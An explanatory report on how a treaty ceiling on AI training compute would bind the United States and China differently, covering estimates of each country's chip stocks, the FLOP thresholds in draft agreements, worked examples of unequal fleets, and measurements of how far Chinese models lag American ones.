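# A shared ceiling on AI training compute: how US and Chinese incentives would diverge

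## What a training ceiling is, and where the two countries start

A training ceiling is an agreed limit on how much computation may go into training a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Draft treaties propose such limits to slow the development of the most capable systems. Developers train those systems on specialised chips, and the United States has several times as many of them as China, its nearest competitor. The two countries would therefore start from very different positions under the same limit.

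No such ceiling exists. As of December 2026 the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, and to nothing beyond that.

The question still matters, because much of the American argument about slowing AI down is about China. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

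### Training, inference and the size of a run

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model data, measures how wrong its outputs are, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training happens in stages. Pretraining builds the model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power, while post-training refines how the model does particular tasks, as Lin explains in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

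Inference is the use of a model after training, when its parameters stay fixed and it answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the training run, but a popular model produces billions of them. Many chips can do either job, so training and inference compete for them. A Chinese industry official forecasts that inference will take up 85% of China's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. If that is roughly right, a limit on training would directly affect only a small part of what a country does with its AI chips.

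The unit for all of this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Two quantities with nearly the same name are easy to confuse. FLOP per second is the speed of a chip. Total FLOP is the amount of work in a whole training run, and it is what a training ceiling would normally limit. Speed and time give the total:

**C = N × P × U × t**

Here C is the total FLOP of the run, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, U the utilisation, and t the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

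An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Running 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) gives 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with 10,000 of the same chips can do the same run in 900 days. So the first effect of a chip shortage is to make training slower, whereas a limit on total FLOP doesn't restrict how long a run takes.

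The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, which hold more detail. A developer who trains in 8-bit can fit about twice as many operations into the same 90 days. An agreement would therefore have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

### Why limit compute and not ability

People who propose ceilings are worried about what a model can do, and they use computing capacity, or compute, as a stand-in for that. Ability is hard to limit directly because a developer can test a model properly only once it exists. Tests on a half-trained version give some warning, but post-training and better tools can add abilities afterwards. If a rule banned building models above some level of ability, a breach would often be discovered only after the developer had committed it. The size of a training run, by contrast, is determined by the four quantities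 in the formula, and a developer has to settle most of them in advance.

Compute also predicts a model's ability well enough to be worth limiting. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), model performance improves predictably with more computing power and data, and most past gains have come simply from using more compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wrote the paper to argue for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so it has reasons to stress the importance of compute. Still, developers' spending is consistent with the claim. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and companies do not keep paying for that growth without a return.

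Training compute is only a loose stand-in for capability. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Its developers achieved this by selecting and cleaning data better. A fixed limit on FLOP will therefore allow more capable models as methods improve.

Inspectors could monitor a ceiling by tracking chips, which are physical objects that few firms make or own. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, Stanford HAI finds. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The largest training systems already hold more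 than 100,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past growth continued, the leading system in 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts of power. A system that large would be hard to hide.

However, counting chips is easy only for someone with access to the building and the sales records. Outsiders estimating China's chips from public evidence have produced ranges whose high end is more than twice the low end, and any bargain would start from those ranges.

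### How much compute each country has

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The best recent comparison of the two countries is an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and data on domestic production. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one.

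*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, put the American advantage at roughly ten to one. Its chart gave the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, which is about six and a half to one. The commentary does not explain the difference between the two figures, which is not evidence of a Chinese recovery. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers only large clusters that could be identified, found about 75% and 15%, or five to one. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) also use Epoch's cluster data, and treat the Chinese share as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

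*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, is the most detailed public estimate of China's compute stock. It adds up the chips Chinese developers get through every route, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
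| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented overseas | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk compares this with a world total of about 20 million. Applying Epoch's 72% to that total would give the United States about 14 million, though nobody has published that figure as a direct count. A companion ChinaTalk piece instead estimated how many chips China's developers would need for the training and inference they evidently do, and also reached 2.8 million. The piece acknowledges that this method involves more guessing, so the match may be partly luck.

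Published shares of world AI compute differ largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggling adds about 3 percentage points, and renting abroad adds about 5 more on ChinaTalk's figures. China's share is therefore about 5% counting only what its companies lawfully own, or about 13% counting everything they can use. A negotiator on either side could defend whichever figure was convenient.

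Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian trade site ServerNews. The institute also estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much training compute as China. That ratio excludes inference, so it does not contradict the seven-to-one ratio for all chips, and it may be more relevant to a training ceiling.

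The Chinese government publishes its own count of the country's computing capacity in exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaflops for June 2025, counted in 16-bit operations. A year later the industry ministry reported 2,185, an increase of 177%, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). 24 Chasa reports that the total had reached 2,592 by the end of September 2026. An exaflop is about a thousand H100s at 16-bit, so the September figure equals about 2.6 million H100s if the ministry still counts in the same way. Without its roughly one million rented chips, the Institute for Progress estimate is 3.6 million inside China, a million more than the official number. One possible reason is that the official count misses smuggled chips.

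### What the estimates leave uncertain

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of China's stock to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It draws on two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000, and scales them up to account for cases that never became public, giving about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by the likely volume each one handles, giving about 700,000. The first result depends almost entirely on the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch puts anywhere from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true total were 1.6 million, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

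Epoch calls its central smuggling estimate roughly a third of China's total, which implies that China has about two million H100-equivalents. The matching rows in ChinaTalk's table add up to 1.8 million. The agreement adds only limited confidence, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip numbers from Epoch and both smuggling estimates build on the same earlier model from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

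Even a perfect count of chips would not settle which country's total should include rented ones. Chinese companies use large data centres in Southeast Asia, some of them full of leading American chips that could not legally be sent to China. Those chips belong to Malaysia's or Singapore's total if counted by location, but to China's if counted by user. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Later evidence suggests otherwise. Lin reports that, according to a person familiar with the developer Moonshot, losing all overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Distance should not much slow a run done entirely at one overseas site. Access to such sites may still shrink, because an American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires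 some of their operators to seek permission.

The number of chips made in China is fairly well known, but their quality is not. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that domestic chips took 41% of the Chinese market in 2025. Export controls have kept that market small, so the share does not mean that China is nearly self-sufficient. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. RAND suggests that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with more power and more difficult engineering. Weaker software and networking would also lower utilisation, the U in the formula, which a count of H100-equivalents does not include.

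Counting chips in H100-equivalents can also understate China's capacity. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, which suits inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, and ChinaTalk counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents in its total, although an H20 may run a finished model better than an H100 does. China's position in inference is therefore probably somewhat stronger than the headline ratio implies.

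### Growth, and what the stocks allow

Both stocks are growing fast. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and China's official tally has grown at a similar pace. If both stocks grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same while the gap in chips widens. But the ratio may also be moving in America's favour. The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures relayed by an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Planned spending also favours America. Chan testified that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, against Alibaba's $53 billion over three years. How much of that spending turns into chips depends on factory output, since CNAS (2026) found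 that chip production now limits the pace of construction.

China still has enough chips for a very large run. The example above used 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. China's stock of 2.8 million supplies about a billion chip-days a year, enough on paper for some 110 such runs, while the American stock would allow more than 550. The practical number is lower, because no country would use all its chips for training, and China's are of many kinds and spread over many sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even so, RAND compares compute to factory equipment, in that a country with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product but gives up volume and variety. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models,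 the most capable of their time. The American advantage is largest in how many models the country can train, test and run at once, and a limit on the size of each training run would not reduce that number.

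## How different kinds of ceiling bind the two countries

Most proposals limit the total FLOP of a single training run. An agreement could instead limit the further training of finished models, the speed of a cluster, the training a whole country does in a year, or the rate at which any of these grows. Because the two countries' chip stocks are so unequal, which country gives something up depends largely on which quantity is limited. How high the limit is set matters as much. A per-run limit that stops developers in both countries can, if set a thousand times higher, stop only American ones.

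### The thresholds in the draft agreements

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed banning models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, regulating those above 10²¹, and holding a yearly conference to review the ban. By 2025, Miotti and new co-authors had raised the ban threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path*, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares such proposals. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, chose the same threshold in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. No training run up to then had used that much compute.

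Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) returned to 10²⁴ in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling, but crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same figure as the threshold for an outright ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the group may have intended a ban.

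| Draft | Ban on one run (FLOP) | Licensing, reporting or monitoring above | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | None |
| Miotti and co-authors, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, for running models |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵, as a ban or a trigger | Not specified | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as an example |
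| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s |

The largest training run with a public estimate is American. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. The best-documented Chinese runs are far smaller. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, at about 4 × 10²⁴. Grok 4 took about 125 times as much compute as R1.

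Both sides of that comparison are out of date. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Calculating K3's training FLOP would also require the amount of training data, and there seems to be no public FLOP estimate. On the American side, Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025.

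Perhaps somebody did and kept it quiet, but companies also have reasons to hold back. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a very large run that would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

The draft bans would have affected known training runs very differently. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped both DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4. A ban at 10²⁵ would have allowed both DeepSeek models, but Grok 4 used fifty times that much compute. A ban at 10²⁷ would have prohibited no known run in either country, and it would affect whatever American companies planned next.

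MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that the limit should sit well below today's frontier because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, which many Chinese companies can afford. With a limit at this level, China's chip shortage barely affects what it can train.

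The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti's 2023 text defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains no extra allowance by training in 8-bit. Aguirre's rules, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, matter most for China. If a developer distils a model, meaning it trains a new model on the old one's outputs, the new model's total includes the compute used to train the old one. A Chinese company that distilled Grok 4 would start with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP already counted, half of the 10²⁷ allowance. But Aguirre doesn't count trial models that developers train and then discard, which helps whichever country can run the most trials.

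### A worked example with two fleets

Suppose, for illustration, that one country has 10 million H100-equivalents and the other has 1 million. These are round numbers rather than estimates. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, so the larger fleet does 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and the smaller 4 × 10²⁰. Every 90 days, each country uses all its chips for one training run at the ceiling, and can use them for anything else in the remaining time.

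| Ceiling (FLOP) | Time on the larger fleet | Time on the smaller fleet | Ratio of capacity left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 10:1 |
| 10²⁵ | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 10:1 |
| 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 3 days | 10.3:1 |
| 10²⁷ | 3 days | 29 days | 14:1 |
| 10²⁸ | 29 days | 290 days | The smaller fleet cannot finish |

The ratio hardly moves until 10²⁶ and then rises quickly. If r is the starting ratio of the fleets, and x is the share of the smaller fleet's 90-day capacity that one run uses up, the ratio afterwards is

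**(r − x) / (1 − x)**

In 90 days the smaller fleet can do about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 32% of that, but only 3% of what the larger fleet can do in the same period. With x at 0.32, the ratio becomes 9.68 / 0.68, or about 14. It would be 19 if x were 0.5, and 91 if x were 0.9. If the country with the smaller fleet matches its rival's largest model, it can therefore have very little compute left for anything else.

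A low ceiling makes the largest run equal in the two countries but leaves their total capacity as unequal as before. With a ceiling of 10²⁵, the smaller fleet could do about 310 runs of the maximum size in 90 days, and the larger about 3,100. These numbers are plausible, since Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could train more than 20 models the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, every month. Lee expected one Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A limit on the final run would also leave the experiments behind it unrestricted, and Epoch AI estimates that the final run is only a minority of what OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend on research compute.

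Only the United States has enough chips to reach a ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP within 90 days, so only it would give anything up. China's smaller fleet could do at most 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, with or without the ceiling. Chinese developers already describe themselves as limited by compute. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

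Even so, a high ceiling would have some value for the country with less compute. With no agreement, the larger fleet could do a run of 3.1 × 10²⁸ in 90 days, ten times the smaller fleet's maximum. A ceiling of 10²⁸ cuts that advantage to about three to one without restricting the smaller fleet. At 10²⁷, both countries could do equally large runs, but the smaller fleet would have to use a third of its chip time to do one. An American negotiator who cared most about having the most capable model would want the highest ceiling on offer, while one who cared about total capacity would give up little by accepting a low one.

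### How far the example holds

The 40% utilisation is optimistic for the smaller fleet because Chinese chips run on software that Epoch AI describes as unstable and poorly documented. If the smaller fleet reached only 20%, its useful capacity would start at a twentieth of the larger fleet's. A run of 10²⁷ would then take 58 days and leave a ratio of about 54:1. If both fleets fell to 20%, the ratio after the run would be about 26:1. The result for a 10²⁷ ceiling therefore depends heavily on utilisation, while at 10²⁵ the run is so short that utilisation has almost no effect on the largest model either side can train.

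Some of China's chips may not belong in the calculation. Epoch AI studied Chinese companies' job advertisements and judges that these companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pretrain large models. About 900,000 of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's total are Chinese-made, so leaving them out would reduce the fleet available for a frontier run by about a third.

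The example assumes the 90-day limit, and the drafts contain nothing like it. With 270 days, the smaller fleet could do a 10²⁷ run and still have most of its time left, and the ratio would rise only to 11:1. With 30 days, the run would take almost all of that time. A run of 10²⁸ would need 290 days, slightly longer than is likely to be worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but that beyond roughly nine months a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods. A country with few chips can therefore make up part of the difference by training for longer, up to about a factor of three over the 90-day case.

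The assumed fleets may be too far apart in size. If the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents and China 2.8 million, as the estimates in the previous section suggest, the starting ratio is 5:1. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the United States about 2 days and China about 10, and the ratio of their remaining capacity would rise only to 5.5:1. A ceiling of 10²⁷ therefore seems to leave most of China's capacity free for other work. A run of 10²⁸ would take China 103 days, just over the time limit.

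Companies train models mostly on their own clusters, but that calculation treats each country as one computer. Huawei's data centre at Horinger holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At the example's speed, it would take almost a year to complete a 10²⁷ run and could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. Epoch projects that it will have 141,000 by early 2028, when the 10²⁷ run would still take nearly seven months. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, going by the 7% comparison in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and would finish the same run in 25 days.

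For a developer confined to a site like Horinger, a ceiling of 10²⁷ already works like the 10²⁸ ceiling in the example, because only its American rivals could reach it in reasonable time. The developer could train with more compute if it rented a large cluster abroad or linked several sites. The level above which a ceiling restrains only American companies is probably between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. It depends more on how far Chinese companies can concentrate their chips than on how many chips China has in total.

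The parties would also have to keep lowering any ceiling to hold ability constant. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and adds that recent data suggest a faster decline. At the threefold rate, the parties would have to lower a 10²⁷ ceiling to about 10²⁶ within roughly two years. A limit that at first restrained only the leader would gradually come within easy reach of both countries and restrain both.

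However, low ceilings are harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. A cluster of 1,000 chips, running at the example's speed, could break a 10²⁴ ceiling in a month but would need 79 years to break a 10²⁷ ceiling. So low ceilings treat the two countries most equally, but either country could break one in an ordinary-looking building.

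Scher and colleagues respond by proposing mandatory monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran at their 16-bit peak throughout. At 40% utilisation, they would need five years.

### Limits on something other than one run

A ceiling on new models does not by itself stop developers from improving existing ones. Scher and colleagues therefore add a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which in their draft includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. The smaller fleet in the example could do that much computation in about four minutes, so the limit would stop both countries at the first serious update, however many chips they had. As an indication of how tight the limit is, Scher and colleagues' estimates for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit,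 although both estimates are rounded and the true difference could be much smaller.

Chinese developers might still lose more than American ones from a limit on post-training. Epoch AI names post-training as one of the few kinds of large-model training for which Chinese developers use domestic chips, and the limit would prohibit most of it. Everyone would still be allowed to run existing models, the strongest of which are American.

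Leaving post-training out of the count would have the opposite effect. Heim and Koessler recommended in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators count only the large pretraining run, because the known relation between compute and performance applies to it. That is reasonable for a rule that only identifies models worth examining. Under a ceiling between rivals, though, it would let the country with more chips use as much compute as it liked to improve each permitted model.

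A limit on cluster speed still lets a developer do a larger run by training for longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the example of a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second at peak, which would allow a cluster of about 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 would be about twelve times over the limit. Horinger, at about 8 × 10¹⁹, would be just under it, though its planned growth would take it past. A cap at this level therefore binds American companies first. At 10¹⁹, the figure in *A Narrow Path*, both sites would be illegal, and the largest permitted cluster, running at 40% utilisation, could do only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ limits the speed at which a finished model runs and does not restrict training clusters.

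A cap on each cluster's speed doesn't limit the number of clusters a country can run. Under a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the larger fleet in the example could fill 1,000 clusters and the smaller 100. This difference matters more if developers can train one model across several clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training across separate sites needed about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips, with similar results. If the technique works at frontier scale, a speed cap without a limit on total FLOP would mostly restrain the country with fewer clusters to combine.

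A cap on national training compute would take away much more of the American advantage. None of the drafts in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes such a cap. Suppose the two countries in the example agreed that neither would use more than 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for training in any 90 days. The country with fewer chips could still use all of them for training. The other could use only a tenth of its chips for training, including both experiments and final runs, and would have nine million left for inference, which the cap doesn't limit. If the cap were instead the same percentage of each country's chips, the ten-to-one ratio in training would remain.

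Such a cap would be difficult to check because inspectors would have to tell training from inference on every large cluster in both countries. Under a limit on single runs, they could concentrate on the clusters big enough to exceed it. The parties would also have to agree which country's total includes rented chips. China would benefit if its companies' runs in Malaysia counted as Malaysian, and the United States would have strong reason to refuse.

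Limits on growth can work against the country that is behind. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a rule that let each country only double its own largest run every year would slow both of them. It would also preserve the 125-fold gap between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 indefinitely. China would need seven years to match Grok 4's training compute, and by then the American limit would be about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The agreement would have to let China grow faster to close the gap. If the Chinese limit rose fivefold a year while the American one doubled, the two limits would be equal after a little over five years.

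The parties could also share one ceiling and raise it on a schedule. Suppose it starts at 10²⁷ and rises fivefold a year, in line with the past trend, while both fleets grow 2.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate of world compute capacity according to Epoch AI. At first both countries can reach the ceiling. After about 21 months, the ceiling exceeds the most compute the smaller fleet can deliver in 90 days, and from then on it restrains only the larger fleet.

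## Whether the country behind would catch up

A common American objection to slowing down is that China would use the time to catch up. Applied to a training ceiling, the argument runs as follows:

1. American developers lead, so they reach the ceiling first and have to stop there.
2. Chinese developers are still below the ceiling and keep improving their models.
3. Eventually they reach it too, and the American lead is gone.

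This assumes that China has enough chips to train at the ceiling, and that its developers can keep improving at a useful speed once they can no longer follow American ones. People who make this argument often also worry that China would ignore the ceiling on reaching it. The American lead would disappear even if China stopped there, but if China kept going, it would move ahead of the United States.

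The assumption about chips holds for ceilings up to about 10²⁶ FLOP. It is doubtful at 10²⁷ and nearly fails at 10²⁸, where the United States would keep part of its lead in training compute. Whether the other assumption holds depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones and how they have stayed so close.

### How far behind Chinese models are

People usually state the gap between American and Chinese models in months. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, from a forward-looking one, the time China will need to match today's best American model. The catch-up argument is about the forward-looking gap, but nearly all published measurements are backward-looking because they can be made from past scores without a forecast.

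Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, after estimating how difficult each benchmark is. Every model to lead this index since 2023 has been American. Epoch has more recently compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This comparison is a reasonable proxy for the national gap because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it.

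Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, published a similar comparison in December 2026, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Raschka scored all the models on one fixed version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a closed model with at least the same score came out.

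Others have used narrower tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, compared the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

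| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| The Decoder, on the British tests | Hacking skills of open-weight and closed models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
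| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, on Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Task length, open-weight and closed models | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | Late 2026 | 64 days |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from how the lag is measured. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, its estimate of the lag rose from four months to six. The average difference in score was 8 points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which implies a lag of about seven months.

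Raschka's figure is low partly because it measures the lag on release day, when a model's lag is smallest. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but by then it was 93 days behind. Most models in the study had a release-day lag of two to six months. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

The true gap is probably larger than most of these figures. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. American companies also delay releasing models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch.

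The gap also changes with each release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' main index in July 2026 but fell to ninth by mid-September after several American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It did worse on hacking, where the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models.

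In April the best open-weight models scored 54 on the same index and the leading American model scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By November the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so it's hard to say how much the gap really widened.

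### The one-year estimate

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, which fits most of the measurements. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

A year is longer than the lead because, in the group's view, much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. If American developers stopped, Chinese ones would slow down too. The figures imply a speed. Let L be the lead, in months of progress at today's pace, and s the speed at which China would progress alone, as a share of today's pace. Then

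**time to catch up = L / s**

If China needs 12 months to close a lead of 4 to 8 months, then s, its pace as a fraction of today's, is between one third and two thirds. At today's pace it would need 4 to 8 months, and at a quarter of that pace it would need 16 to 32.

The AI Futures Project shows no calculation behind the year, so it is best read as an informed guess. There is one forecast to compare it with. scaling01 fitted trend lines to past scores and projected when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. The national trend gives 11 months after that release. The trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the fastest-improving Chinese developers, give about nine, with a range for Z.ai of 6.6 to 12.5. (Mythos Preview has no official score on Epoch's index, so scaling01 had to convert one from Anthropic's own version.)

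Those trends come from a period when Chinese developers could learn from each new American model. Scaling01's figures suggest they need nine to eleven months to reach a fixed target with that help, and the AI Futures Project thinks they need about twelve without most of it. The difference is surprisingly small given how much weight the group puts on the lost help, so either the help matters less than the group believes or its estimate of a year is too short.

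Both forecasts are about ability, and China could match a frozen American model's ability long before its own training runs reached the ceiling. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148 in January 2026. Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025 with almost 90 times as much compute. Epoch considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size, so OpenAI's GPT-5 may be a fairer comparison. It scored 150 in August 2025 with about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The compute figures for both American models are speculative, and the error ranges of all three scores overlap.

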